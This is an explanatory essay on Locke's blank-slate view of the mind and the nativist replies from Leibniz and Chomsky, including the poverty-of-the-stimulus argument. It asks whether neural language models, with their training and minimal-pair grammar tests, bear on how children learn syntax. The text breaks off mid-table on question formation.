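# Locke's blank slate and language learning: what neural network experiments show

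## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

No newborn speaks English, Japanese or Warlpiri, yet by about the age of four children typically have a mature command of the syntax of the language around them, as Cain notes in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*. Syntax is the rules for combining words into phrases and sentences. Children learn it from a modest amount of talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* cites an estimate of two to seven million words a year, or 10 to 35 million by the fifth birthday. Kodner, Payne and Heinz, in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, call fluency after so little exposure "the central mystery of language learning".

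The question is how much of a child's knowledge of language comes from experience. Some of it clearly does. A child in Leeds says "cat" and a child in Ljubljana says "mačka", and only their different experience can explain that, as Dupre points out in *Innateness and Language*. Other knowledge is harder to trace. If someone says "He trusted Jack after seeing Mary", a listener who missed the last name cannot ask "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?", although anyone could guess what the question meant. Children reliably come to know that such questions are wrong, but *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) observes that their parents do not explain this.

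In 1690 the English philosopher John Locke held that the mind begins without ideas and gets them from experience, a view known as the blank slate, or *tabula rasa*. His opponents thought that much of the mind's content was there from the start, and in the twentieth century the American linguist Noam Chomsky made language their leading example. Engineers have since built language models, computer systems that take in large amounts of text and then produce grammatical sentences of their own. Some writers now treat these systems as an experiment that settles the dispute, though they disagree about which side was right.

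### What empiricists and nativists disagree about

Nativism about language is the view that learning a language requires innate knowledge or constraints specific to language. Empiricism here means the view that knowledge of language comes from experience, through general learning abilities that a child also uses to learn other things. Dupre counts a trait as innate to the extent that its structure does not come from the creature's interactions with its surroundings. By that definition, an innate trait can appear years after birth, as adult teeth do.

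Arguments on this subject often run together three questions that can have different answers.

Does the mind start with ideas? An idea, in Locke's sense, is whatever is present to the mind when it thinks, such as the look of white or the notion of a horse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *British Empiricism* counts people as empiricists if they accept "Locke's Axiom", that every idea traces back to some particular experience.

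Locke denied that people are born with ideas, but he accepted several inborn abilities. The mind's natural powers, such as perceiving, remembering and comparing, are traditionally called faculties. On Locke's view, a newborn that has never seen anything white has no idea of white, but it may well have the eyesight and memory that will soon give it one. Someone who denies inborn ideas can therefore accept any number of inborn abilities.

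Whether any of those abilities are specific to language is a separate question from whether they are inborn, as an experiment on word learning shows. A young child who is shown a dog, a cat and an animal with an unfamiliar name, and is asked for "the lemur", will pick the unfamiliar animal. The psychologist Ellen Markman proposed that children assume each thing has just one name, so they take a new word to name something they don't yet have a name for. Dupre thinks there are strong reasons to call some assumption like this inborn, because children use it so early. But a border collie named Rico, which had learned the names of objects, could work out the meaning of a new word by the same sort of elimination. So the child's ability may be inborn and still be a general habit of learning that happens to be useful for words.

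Nearly everyone in the present dispute accepts inborn abilities. The view that denies them, on which the mind begins with no ideas and no built-in way of learning either, is the strong blank slate, and it has few defenders. Gary Marcus, a psychologist on the nativist side, came close to writing it down as a formula. He treated cognition as a function

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

in which a stands for algorithms, r for the formats in which a mind represents information, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. The empiricist, on Marcus's reading, sets k and r to zero and a to some bare minimum, and leaves the rest to e. Buckner (2023), in *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, objects that this is a caricature. A mind with no structure at all would learn as little from experience as a slab of rock does, and nearly all influential empiricists have acknowledged it.

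The record supports Buckner, at least for the twentieth century. W. V. Quine was an empiricist philosopher and an ally of the behaviorists, who explained what people say and do by stimulus and reward. He wrote that the behaviorist was "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck" in innate equipment. Chomsky agreed that both sides accepted innate structure. In a passage that King (2024) quotes in *Large Language Models and the Rationalist-Empiricist Debate*, he wrote that "No rational person denies this" and said that the real issue was what the structure is like.

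Present-day empiricists, as Dupre describes them, appeal to complex minds with a good deal of inborn structure and deny only that any of it exists for the sake of learning language. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, for example, credits children with an inborn capacity to find patterns and another for sharing goals and knowledge with other people, which he thinks first appears at around nine months. On his theory, as Cain reports it, these capacities evolved for general learning and for cooperation, and children apply them to language. Chomsky thinks there is also a language faculty, something like an organ of the mind. He calls its initial state universal grammar, a set of inborn, language-specific constraints on what a human language can be.

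### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network trained to predict words in text, usually the next word. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds the products, applies a fixed operation to the sum and passes the result on. Training changes the weights, and a large model has billions of them. Before training, the weights have random values, so van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, describe the model at this stage as "pure noise".

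Training repeats one small cycle a vast number of times. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text, such as "To be or not to". The network's output is a probability for every item in its vocabulary, an estimate of how likely that item is to come next. (The items are tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words.) The program then looks up the word that really does come next and works out the size of the error, or loss:

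loss = −log P(true next token, given all the tokens before it)

Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a realistic size. With random weights, "be" gets a probability of about 1 in 50,000, and the loss, using natural logarithms, is about 10.8. If training raises this probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1.

The program then adjusts the weights. For each one, it calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It then repeats the process on another stretch of text. The true next word serves as the error signal, as Piantadosi explains in *Modern language models refute Chomsky’s approach to language* (2024), so nobody has to check the predictions by hand. Nobody supplies a definition of a noun or a rule that sentences have subjects, either. If the trained model follows the grammar of English, it does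 so because that made the next word easier to predict.

Companies that make chatbots train the model further on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its answers, but arguments about grammar mostly concern the earlier stage, when the model only predicts text. Some models fill in a hidden word using the text on both sides of it. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, doubt that these models are good stand-ins for a child, since a child learns to produce sentences and these models cannot.

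### Testing a model with minimal pairs

The probability of a sentence depends on what people are likely to talk about as well as on how they say it, so researchers cannot test whether a model has learned a rule of grammar just by checking whether it assigns a high probability to grammatical sentences. The standard example is Chomsky's, from 1957. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, but it is nonsense that hardly anyone would have said before him.

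Researchers get around this with minimal pairs: two sentences that differ in one respect, one grammatical and one not. The model passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. Millière and Buckner use a pair that begins like this:

- The keys to the cabinet are …
- The keys to the cabinet is …

A model's probability for a string of words is the product of its probabilities for each word given the words before it. Both strings open with the same five words, so those factors are equal and only the verb's probability matters to the comparison. Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 0.12 and "is" a probability of 0.03. The grammatical string is then four times as probable as the other, and the model passes.

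The singular noun "cabinet" is placed right beside the verb to catch models that match each verb to the nearest noun. Such a model would wrongly favor "is". A model that follows the grammatical rule has to match the verb to its subject, "keys", which is further away. A model that guessed would get any one pair right half the time, so one success is weak evidence. Researchers therefore test many pairs for each rule and report the percentage that the model gets right.

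Bazin and colleagues relay an objection to this method from Leivada and colleagues, that people can judge a single sentence without seeing an alternative version beside it, so the test holds models to a lower standard. A model may also pass by relying on a shallow regularity that the test's designers overlooked. This second problem is more serious for the question of how grammar is learned, and researchers try to address it by controlling the training text or by altering the network's internal states to see whether its answers change.

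### Why a model looks like a test case, and what people conclude from it

Language models are appealing as evidence only because nobody wrote a grammar into them. Before training, a model seemingly has no knowledge of language and no leaning toward one kind of grammar over another, and after training it produces sentences much as an adult speaker does. If that description is right, the model is proof that a learner can get its grammar from data without inborn equipment for language, and the nativist claim that no such learner could succeed is false.

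The description needs checking, however, because every learner has some inductive bias, meaning anything other than the data that makes it prefer one generalization to another that fits the data equally well. Engineers can build in such a bias without writing any rules. Most current models use a design called the transformer, whose attention mechanism lets the network relate a word to others far away in the text. Its designers had language in mind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that such designs already favor the kind of structure that human grammars have. A model's preset conditions, which are its structure, learning rule, goal and starting state before it is trained on any language, therefore need the same scrutiny as a child's.

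The amount of data is a more obvious problem. The largest models train on tens of trillions of tokens. A child who heard seven million words a year would need roughly a million years to hear ten trillion. Researchers have therefore turned to small models and to training sets of 10 million or 100 million words, which are much closer to what a child hears. Most of these models still learn from text alone, without conversation, though a few experiments add pictures. If a model succeeded under these restrictions, it would show that grammar can be learned from such data, but not whether children learn it that way.

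Writers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same neural networks. Piantadosi holds that modern language models vindicate learning from experience. He argues that they discovered grammar without the methods some linguists had insisted on, and that their success undermines strong claims that language is innate. Van Oostendorp and D’Alessandro describe and reject the boldest form of this inference, that if a model can acquire language with nothing set in advance, then a human being can also learn it as a blank slate. They attribute the view to Geoffrey Hinton too, a pioneer of neural networks who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Hinton's remarks in *Hinton on Chomsky* (2024), transcribed from an interview on the day of the prize, are more limited. He said that neural networks are much better at processing language than anything Chomsky's school has produced, which is not a claim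 about how children learn. Buckner defends a milder view, that the successes of neural networks support a moderate empiricism that allows the mind many inborn abilities but no inborn theories or concepts.

On the other side, Childers, Hvorecký and Majer (2023), in *Empiricism in the foundations of cognition*, conclude that current deep learning offers empiricism no strong encouragement. According to King, they argue that neural networks succeed only because they have built-in biases, much as Quine had to credit the child with innate equipment, and that the need for such equipment undermines the empiricist's position. Others go further and say that the models vindicate the nativist tradition outright. Piantadosi argues against inborn equipment for language in particular, while Childers and colleagues treat a built-in bias of any kind as evidence against empiricism.

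## What Locke said about how words are learned

Locke's account of how words are learned is scattered through *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, and readers have to assemble it from passages he wrote for other purposes. He recalls that the book began when five or six friends met in his rooms and got stuck on a different subject, and he suggested that they first find out what the human mind was able to deal with. One of the friends, James Tyrrell, noted in his own copy that the subject had been morality and revealed religion, as Wolfe (2022) reports in *Rethinking early modern empiricism*. Locke thought of discussing words only after he had begun to write.

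Scholars cite the *Essay* by book, chapter and section, so III.ix.9 is Book III, chapter 9, section 9. Chapter numbers in Book I differ between editions because some count Locke's Introduction as the first chapter. The opening attack on innate principles is I.ii in the Oxford edition, which most scholars use, and I.i in editions that leave the Introduction unnumbered. Book III, on words, is free to read in Project Gutenberg's *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2* (2004).

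### The case against innate principles

Locke's opponents held that every soul is born with certain truths stamped on it. Their main evidence was that everyone accepts these truths. Locke tested the claim on the two maxims of logic that seemed most likely to be inborn: that whatever is, is, and that nothing can both be and not be.

Locke replies at I.ii.3 that universal agreement on a principle, even if it existed, would not prove the principle innate if people could have reached that agreement in another way. He has already given the example of colors, since nobody supposes that a creature able to get ideas of colors through its eyes is born with them.

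He then denies that the agreement exists. He says that children have never thought of either maxim, and neither have "idiots", then the usual word for people with severe intellectual disabilities. A defender could answer that the maxims are in the child's mind unnoticed, but Locke finds this hardly intelligible. He says at I.ii.5 that to imprint a truth on a mind is to make the mind perceive it, and that no proposition can be "in the mind which it never yet knew".

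The defender might fall back on calling a truth innate if people are born able to learn it, but then every truth that anyone learns is innate, and the word no longer separates the special truths from the rest. Nobody had denied that people are born with this ability. Locke writes of those who reject innate principles, himself included, "The capacity, they say, is innate; the knowledge acquired".

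Others said that people recognize the maxims once they reach the use of reason. Locke answers that if this means people discover the maxims by reasoning, then the theorems of mathematics are innate too, because people also discover those by reasoning. He also finds it odd that people would need reasoning to find something already engraved in their minds.

Most of this argument rests on the premise that a mind must at some time have noticed whatever is in it. Without that premise, children's ignorance shows only that they have not looked into their own minds. Leibniz rejected the premise, and a modern nativist must reject it too, since hardly anyone could state the rule that makes "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" ungrammatical. Everything Locke attacks in I.ii is a proposition, something a person could state and agree to. His argument about universal assent therefore does not apply to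 an inborn tendency to group words in one way and not another, which is not a proposition.

### White paper and the two sources of ideas

Locke begins Book II with the question of where ideas come from if people are not born with them. At II.i.2 he asks the reader to suppose that the mind is "white paper, void of all characters, without any ideas", where "characters" means written marks. He answers that the ideas come from experience.

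Locke divides experience into sensation and reflection. Through sensation, outside objects act on the senses and give the mind its ideas of yellow, cold, soft and bitter. Through reflection, the mind notices its own operations and gets ideas of perceiving, doubting, reasoning and willing. Locke says that reflection "might properly enough be called 'internal sense'". At II.i.5 he challenges his readers to search their own minds for any idea that did not come from one of these two sources. He also describes a child kept until adulthood in a place where everything is black or white. He thinks the child would have no more idea of scarlet than someone who has never eaten an oyster has of its taste.

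Locke's account of reflection, the mind's observation of its own operations, explains his view better than his famous comparison of the mind to white paper. People can observe themselves doubting only if they can already doubt. A child must remember things before it can notice itself remembering and so form an idea of memory. For Locke, the idea of each mental operation comes from experience, but the power to perform it must exist first. Paper has no such powers, so the comparison applies only to the mind's ideas.

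### One word from start to finish

Locke uses "white" as an example often enough that a reader can trace the whole process of learning the word, though he never does this himself for any single word.

The child first has to be able to make the sound. At III.i.1 Locke says that God made human beings with an inclination and a need to keep company with their own kind, and that nature shaped their organs to produce articulate sounds. Parrots can learn to make these sounds too, so to have language a speaker must also be able to use them as signs of "internal conceptions".

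The child also needs the idea. It gets this by looking at something white, such as milk. White is a simple idea, one uniform appearance with no parts, so at III.iv.4 Locke holds that no definition can convey it. (His best-known illustration is a blind man's attempt to understand scarlet.)

Then somebody connects the sound with the idea. At III.ix.9 Locke says that people usually show children the thing "and then repeat to them the name that stands for it". His examples are "white", "sweet", "milk", "sugar", "cat" and "dog". With constant use the connection grows so strong that the sound calls up the idea almost as readily as seeing the thing would.

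Locke argues at III.ii.1 that words have no natural connection to the ideas they stand for, since if they did, all people would speak one language. He calls the link between word and idea arbitrary. Jonathan Bennett notes in his modernized text of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (2004) that in Locke's day "arbitrary" meant dependent on human choice and did not imply a random choice.

The child's word now stands for the idea in the child's own mind. Locke argues at III.ii.2 that it could not stand for anything else, because people who applied a word to something they had no idea of would not know what it stood for, and so it would stand for nothing. He accepts the awkward consequence that two people can use the same word with different meanings and never find out. A child who has noticed nothing about gold except its shining yellow will call the same color in a peacock's tail "gold".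 Someone more observant adds great weight to the idea, someone else adds that gold melts, and each of them means by "gold" only what they have included in their own idea. Speakers generally assume that their listeners have the same idea and do not stop to check. Locke thinks common use keeps meanings close enough for ordinary conversation, but not for philosophy.

So far, "white" might name only how this milk looks this morning. To be useful, it has to become general. Most words are general, and in III.iii Locke gives three reasons why they have to be. First, no one could remember a separate name for every sheep, crow and leaf. Second, such names would be useless in conversation, because a listener who had never seen that crow would not know what its name meant. Third, they would do little to improve knowledge, which grows by sorting things into kinds.

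Locke held that everything that exists is particular, so the mind has to make general ideas itself. It does this by abstraction, which means leaving out the time, the place and whatever else ties an idea to one individual. In his example of "white" (II.xi.9), the mind sees in chalk or snow today the color it got from milk yesterday, considers that appearance alone, and lets it represent every other case of the same kind.

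At III.iii.7 he describes the same process for the word "man", by which he means any human being. A baby's ideas of its nurse and its mother are like pictures of those two people, and the names "Nurse" and "Mamma" refer only to them. Later the child observes that many other things resemble them in shape and in other ways. It forms an idea of what they all share and calls it "man", as the people around it do. The child makes this idea without adding anything, by leaving out of its complex ideas of Peter, James, Mary and Jane what is peculiar to each. If it also leaves out the human shape and keeps only a body with life, sense and spontaneous motion, it has the idea of an animal. Leaving out still more gives it the ideas of a living thing, a body and finally being.

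Locke held that people form general ideas by removing details from particular ones. His account therefore doesn't require innate general ideas for sorting experience, but it does require a mind that removes the right details.

### Words that nobody can point to

A parent can teach a child the word "milk" by showing the child some milk, but can't teach "gratitude" that way. "Gratitude" stands for what Locke calls a mixed mode, a complex idea that the mind puts together from unlike parts without copying a pattern in nature. The idea of a procession, for example, combines people, robes, candles, movements and sounds. The idea of murder includes an intention, which nobody can see, and Locke remarks that the only visible part of a murder may be someone pulling a trigger (III.ix.7).

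Locke says children usually learn these words in the reverse order, hearing the name first and working out afterwards what it stands for. He asks "what one of a thousand" forms the ideas of glory and ambition before hearing the words (III.v.15). Other people sometimes explain the meaning, but more often they leave children to work it out, and few children take much trouble over it. He concludes that moral words, as most people use them, are "little more than bare sounds" or have only a loose and confused meaning (III.ix.9).

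The name also helps form the idea. Nothing in nature holds the parts of a mixed mode together, so Locke compares the name to a knot that ties them (III.v.10). English speakers treat killing with the point of a sword as a separate kind of action because English has the word "stabbing". People in a country without such a word would not treat it as separate. Locke takes the many words that have no equivalent in other languages as proof that people assemble these ideas to suit their own customs.

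Locke says that children learn words like "white" and "cat" roughly as summaries of his work often describe, by acquiring an idea and then a label for it, although he allows that even here the name may come first. For a large part of the adult vocabulary, he says the word comes before the idea, and he plainly thought that children could pick up and use a great many words before they had any clear idea to go with them. This is consistent with his empiricism, because the parts from which a child finally builds the idea of murder (a person, a death, an intention) still have to come from sensation and reflection.

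Another group of words, particles such as "but", stands for no ideas at all. Locke discusses them in chapter III.vii, which is the nearest he comes to a discussion of grammar. Particles show what the mind is doing with its ideas. "Is" and "is not" show that it is affirming or denying something, and other particles show how one statement bears on the next. Locke finds five different uses of "but". In "I saw but two plants" it limits the claim to two, and in "but to say no more" it shows that the speaker is breaking off before the end. He adds that some particles carry the sense of a whole sentence.

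The word "is" lets a speaker use "white" in a sentence such as "A man is white." At III.viii.1, Locke says this sentence means that the thing that fits the speaker's abstract idea of a man also has the power to produce the idea of whiteness in anyone with ordinary eyesight. He does not say how a child comes to understand the sentence or to build another like it.

### What the child brings to the task

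In Locke's account, a child needs several mental powers to get from first seeing milk to having a general word for its color. Locke discusses these powers in turn in chapters ix to xi of Book II, and never suggests that a child acquires them from experience.

| Power | Where Locke treats it | Its part in learning "white" |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | II.ix | The child sees the milk and hears the word |
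| Memory | II.x | The child keeps both, so the sound can bring back the look |
| Comparison | II.xi.4 | The child notices that snow looks like milk |
| Composition | II.xi.6 | The child joins white, sweet and wet into one idea, milk |
| Abstraction | II.xi.9 | The child ignores the cup and the kitchen and keeps the color |

He also includes discernment, the ability to tell one idea from another, without which there would be nothing to compare. The inclination to be sociable, the organs of speech and the capacity to use sounds as signs also belong on the list. The last two bear directly on language, though neither favors one kind of grammar over another.

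Locke and his opponents agreed that these powers are natural. At I.ii.2 he describes their position as the view that people bring innate principles into the world as really as they bring their "inherent faculties". He then attacks the principles but not the faculties. His own case relies on the faculties, since he plans to show how people can reach all their knowledge "barely by the use of their natural faculties" (I.ii.1).

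Locke's parrot example supports the same point. A parrot in the nursery sees the same milk as the child and hears the same word, and it may learn to say the word just as well, but it does not learn a language. The strong blank slate could not explain this difference. Locke explains it by what each can do with what it sees and hears. At II.xi.10 he says that animals do not form abstract ideas at all, and that the power to form them sets humans apart.

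Locke also thought that children differ from birth. Duschinsky (2012), in *Tabula Rasa and Human Nature*, points to a sentence in *Some Thoughts Concerning Education* (1693) where Locke writes that "God has stamped certain characters upon men's minds". Locke rejects almost the same image in Book I, but here he uses it for natural tendencies and aptitudes, which a teacher should study and work with, not for truths that a child knows.

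### Where the label "tabula rasa" came from

The Latin phrase *tabula rasa* does not occur in the published *Essay*. An editor added it in square brackets after "white paper" in the online text of II.i.2 at marxists.org. The image is much older than Locke. According to Duschinsky, Aristotle compared the mind to a writing tablet with nothing yet written on it, and the Latin translation used by the medieval philosopher Albertus Magnus called this tablet a *tabula rasa*. Strictly, the phrase means a wax tablet wiped clean. By 1682, eight years before the date on the *Essay*'s title page, the English writer William Payne could describe the comparison as a commonplace. Benjamin Whichcote, a preacher whose sermons Locke admired, used "white paper" and a version of the Latin phrase side by side.

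Locke also used the Latin phrase when he was not writing for publication. It appears in his early *Essays on the Law of Nature* and in both surviving drafts of the *Essay* that Duschinsky examines. In Draft B, Locke says the soul is at first "perfectly rasa tabula, quite void" of any notion, idea or knowledge.

Locke also wrote a summary of the *Essay*, which appeared in French in 1688. *An Advertisement for the Publication of Abridgements of the Essay concerning Human Understanding* (Major and Minkov, 2022) compares the French with a shorter English version that Locke corrected in his own hand, and argues that the English is the better guide to his intentions. In the English version, Locke opens by saying he has tried to prove that the mind is at first *rasa tabula*. He then passes over the rest of Book I as a preliminary debate.

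Duschinsky is right that the phrase is missing from the published book, but Locke himself, not his enemies, chose it to sum up what Book I was meant to prove. Duschinsky has a good case on the more important question of what Locke meant by it. In the drafts, as in the *Essay*, the mind begins without ideas but can already compare, unite and enlarge whatever ideas it receives.

According to Duschinsky, the picture of a mind with no form of its own came later, largely through Leibniz, who repeatedly used the phrase "tabula rasa" when he criticized the *Essay*. "Locke's tabula rasa" then became what Duschinsky calls a "whipping post", an extreme view that writers mention to make their own look moderate. The familiar English version owes much to A. A. Brill, who introduced Freud to American readers. In 1921 Brill wrote that for Freud the newborn's mind was, "in the words of Locke, a tabula rasa,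 a blank slate".

Wolfe goes further and argues that the image of Locke as a standard empiricist is a later construction. German historians writing after Immanuel Kant, around 1800, sorted earlier philosophers into empiricists and rationalists so that Kant would appear to have reconciled them. Twentieth-century philosophers then added a theory in which a passive mind receives raw data from the senses. In Wolfe's view, Locke held no such theory ("There is no passive mind in Locke") and studied the mind mainly to help people conduct their lives.

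Locke says at II.i.25 of the Essay that the understanding is "merely passive" when it receives simple ideas, since people cannot choose how milk looks when they open their eyes. The mind becomes active afterwards, when it compares, combines and abstracts from those ideas.

The traditional reading also has solid evidence behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness* presents Locke as the arch anti-nativist. Both sides agreed that experience contributes to knowledge, but Locke's opponents added innate principles. If he could account for knowledge without those principles, his explanation was simpler and theirs was unnecessary. On this view, the attack in Book I matters less than the positive account that follows, which may be why he gave Book I so little space in his summary. The denial of innate ideas still mattered to his contemporaries.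 In the preface to the *Essay*, Locke complains that some people had condemned the summary without reading it because it denied innate ideas. Wolfe also grants that Locke calls the mind "void of all Characters".

The two readings conflict less than they seem to. The traditional one is about content, and it is right that Locke thought newborns have no inborn ideas or truths. But he also thought they have many inborn powers, which is the revisionist point, so he accepted the blank slate but not the strong blank slate.

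### What Locke leaves unexplained

"The nurse feeds the child" and "The child feeds the nurse" contain the same words and, on Locke's account, call up the same ideas. But their meanings differ, and English speakers can tell them apart only by word order. Locke does not explain in Book III how a child learns this. Particles do not help, since both sentences contain the same ones. He remarks at III.vii.3 that other writers had worked hard on cases, genders, moods and tenses, and he seems content to leave the subject to them. But those writers set out the rules of languages for people who could already speak, which does not explain how a child finds the rules.

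Locke's theory could be extended to say that children compare sentences as they compare milk and snow, and abstract the pattern that the sentences share. Locke does not suggest this, and his examples are not enough to support it, because children can see the color that milk shares with snow, but nobody can see or hear that "the nurse" is the subject of a sentence.

Particles such as "but" raise a separate difficulty, because a parent cannot show what they mean by holding up an object. A child may notice by reflection that its own mind is limiting a claim or breaking off a thought, but it would still have to discover which of these acts "but" marks when someone else says it.

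The second gap is in the simplest part of the theory, the lesson in which someone shows a child a thing and says its name. Locke's list at III.ix.9 includes "white", "sweet" and "milk", and a parent could teach all three with the same cup of milk, so the child has to work out whether a word means the color, the taste or the drink. Locke saw that children can get this wrong, as the child in his peacock example does. But he uses the mistake to show that people's words stand for their own ideas, and he does not ask why the child settled on the color or how most children come to settle on what adults mean.

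Locke says at III.iii.13 that nature makes many things alike and that the mind sorts them by the likeness it observes. But things can be alike in more than one way. Milk is like snow in color and like water in being liquid. Peter, James, Mary and Jane share a human shape, but they also all wear clothes and are all bigger than the baby. A learner cannot tell which common features matter from the instruction to keep what is common and drop the rest.

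More examples would narrow the possible meanings. A child who hears "white" said of milk, chalk and snow can rule out "liquid" and "cold", but not yet "pale" or "lighter than the table". Markman's one-name assumption would also help, because a child who already knew the word "milk" would take "white" to mean something other than milk. Locke does not credit children with any such assumption.

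## The nativist reply, from Leibniz to Chomsky

The German philosopher G. W. Leibniz wrote the fullest early answer to Locke, *New Essays on Human Understanding* (Jonathan Bennett's modernized text, 2005). In it, a speaker called Philalethes presents Locke's views and another called Theophilus presents Leibniz's. Leibniz finished the book at about the time Locke died, in 1704, but it appeared only about half a century after Leibniz's death.

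Leibniz agreed that people could know nothing without the senses, but he denied that the senses supply everything they know. He compared the mind to a block of marble instead of Locke's blank page. A uniform block would suit any figure equally well, but the veins in another block might already mark out the shape of Hercules. In that case, Leibniz wrote, "Hercules would be in a way innate in it", though someone would still have to work to expose the veins and polish them. He held that ideas and truths are innate in people in the same way, as inclinations and tendencies rather than as thoughts they already have at birth.

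Leibniz disputed Locke's premise that a mind must at some time have noticed whatever is in it. Philalethes, who speaks for Locke, admits that memory stores many things people know but are not thinking about. Theophilus, who speaks for Leibniz, asks why nature could not also have stored something there that nobody ever learned. He adds that everyone relies on the principle that nothing can both be and not be, even if they have never put it into words. They rely on it, for instance, when they are annoyed by a liar who contradicts himself. He says people need such principles to think, as they need muscles and tendons to walk.

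Leibniz's main argument for innate truths was about necessary truths, such as those of mathematics, rather than language. People experience only particular cases, he argued, and no number of cases can prove that something must always be so. The Greeks and Romans always saw day turn into night within twenty-four hours, but they would have been wrong to expect the same near the North Pole. Yet people know that the truths of arithmetic and geometry hold without exception, so he concluded that their proof must come from the mind itself. The rules of English are not necessary truths, so this argument cannot show that anyone is born with them. Later nativists kept only its form: people know something that their experience could not have taught them, so the mind must have supplied it.

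Locke had already granted the mind its natural faculties, so Leibniz had to claim more. In an older translation of his *New Essays*, Leibniz denies that the mind brings only a "naked faculty", a mere ability to understand a truth when it meets one. Wax has that kind of ability, since it will take any shape. Leibniz thinks the mind has "a disposition, an aptitude, a preformation" toward certain truths. Unlike Locke's power of comparing, which works on any two ideas without favoring a particular result, a disposition favors some results from the start.

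Leibniz thought his view was close to Locke's. He argued that Locke had accepted reflection as a source of ideas, and that to reflect is to attend to what is already within us, so Locke was halfway to admitting that "we are innate to ourselves". This overstates their agreement, because Locke held that these ideas arrive only when the mind observes itself at work. Still, innate tendencies of some kind, like the veins in Leibniz's marble, would help Locke's child choose which likeness between milk and snow to keep when it learns "white". The marble comparison leaves open how specific these tendencies would be. They might incline a child toward many kinds of patterns or only toward certain grammars, and only the second would be nativism about language.

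### Skinner's theory of speech and Chomsky's review

In 1957 the American psychologist B. F. Skinner published *Verbal Behavior*, which explained speech using principles from his experiments on animals. In the basic experiment, a rat is kept in a box with a bar. When it happens to press the bar, a food pellet drops, and it then presses more often. Skinner called the pellet a reinforcer. If pellets drop only while a light is flashing, the rat learns to press only then. An experimenter can train quite elaborate behavior by rewarding closer and closer approximations to it. Skinner thought that adults shape a child's speech in the same way, by responding to some early sounds and not to others, until the child says "red" when seeing something red.

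In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky (1959) accepted the laboratory results but argued that Skinner's technical terms lost their meaning outside the laboratory. Skinner said that subtle properties of a painting control the response "Dutch". But someone looking at the same painting might say that it clashes with the wallpaper or hangs too low, and Skinner could only reply that a different property controlled that remark. He could explain any remark this way but could not predict one, because nobody could identify the property until the person had spoken. Chomsky added that he had often used the words "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" although neither the man nor the city had ever been a stimulus to him.

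Chomsky also thought Skinner was wrong that children need careful training by adults to learn a language. He noted that a young child of immigrants may pick up a second language very quickly from other children in the street. People also understand sentences that do not resemble, in any simple way, those they have heard before. Chomsky inferred that a child in some sense constructs a grammar from what it hears. Since all normal children do this quickly, he suggested that human beings are "somehow specially designed" for the task. He also wrote that the child's abilities "may be largely innate" or may develop through learning or the growth of the nervous system, and that no evidence yet supported a specific claim about the share of each.

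Textbooks often present Chomsky as the winner, according to *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?*, a later reassessment that also grants that Skinner overstated his case. But Chomsky's arguments against Skinner do not refute Locke. Locke's child has ideas, compares them and means something by its words, and Skinner wanted to explain speech without any of that. In a preface to a 1967 reprint of his review, Chomsky described his target as "empiricist" speculation in general, with Skinner as its most careful representative. The review's arguments do not refute empiricism in general, because an empiricist can agree that stimulus and reward fail to explain speech and still credit the child with memory, comparison and a gift for finding patterns. Chomsky needed another argument to rule out that kind of learner.

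### The poverty of the stimulus, premise by premise

That argument is the poverty of the stimulus. It holds that what children hear is too thin to fix the grammar they reliably arrive at, so something inborn must fill the gap. Dupre sets it out in steps, which in plainer words are these:

1. Children come to know a certain fact about their language (the target).
2. They hear a certain body of speech, in certain circumstances.
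3. They have certain general learning abilities.
4. Those abilities, applied to that speech, could not give them the target.
5. So something else, which is inborn, helps them to reach it.
6. That something is specific to language.
7. So children have inborn equipment that is specific to language.

Steps 5 and 7 are conclusions, and the others are premises that a critic can attack.

The first premise may be wrong about what children learn. Ramsey and Stich (1990), in *Connectionism and Three Levels of Nativism*, point out that Chomsky's version assumes speakers come to store a grammar in their heads as a system of rules. If speakers have something else that produces the same judgments, a child does not have to discover those rules.

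The second premise concerns the child's evidence, which Ramsey and Stich describe as poor in three ways. A child hears a small and haphazard sample of the sentences it will eventually be able to use and judge. The sample includes slips of the tongue, unfinished thoughts and scraps of nonsense. And children, unlike linguists, rarely learn that a particular string is ungrammatical or that two sentences mean the same. Dupre's examples show why the third problem matters. A child who hears "Selim will sell his car and his bike" and "What will Selim sell?" might reasonably try "What will Selim sell his car and?" If children hear only grammatical sentences, nothing they hear shows them that this question is ungrammatical.

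The fourth premise is the hardest to establish, because it is a claim that something cannot be done. Showing that one simple learning method fails does not show that better ones would fail too, so the strength of the premise depends on how good the list of abilities in step 3 is. Even if the premise holds, step 6 needs a separate argument, since an inborn ability need not be specific to language.

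The two sides also disagree about how many such arguments have to succeed. Dupre says that a critic who rejects nativism must answer every instance of the argument, for every target. Scholz and Pullum, in *Irrational Nativist Exuberance*, think that one surviving instance would do little to vindicate nativists, who have claimed that inborn principles are abundant. They define linguistic nativism as the view that most of language acquisition depends on unlearned knowledge or mechanisms specialized for language, and its rival as the view that very little does. By those definitions, a single unlearned rule would not settle the main dispute, though it would refute anyone who claimed that no part of grammar is inborn.

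### Two rules for asking a question

The standard target is the way English speakers form yes/no questions. To turn "The man is happy" into a question, a speaker puts "is" at the front. (Linguists class this "is" with the auxiliaries, the small verbs such as "can" and "will" that move in questions.) A learner could sum up such examples in either of two rules:

| Statement | Move the first auxiliary | Move the main-clause auxiliary |
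|---|---|---|
| The man is happy | Is the man happy? | Is the man happy? |
| The man who is tall is happy | Is the man who tall is happy? | Is the man who is tall happy? |

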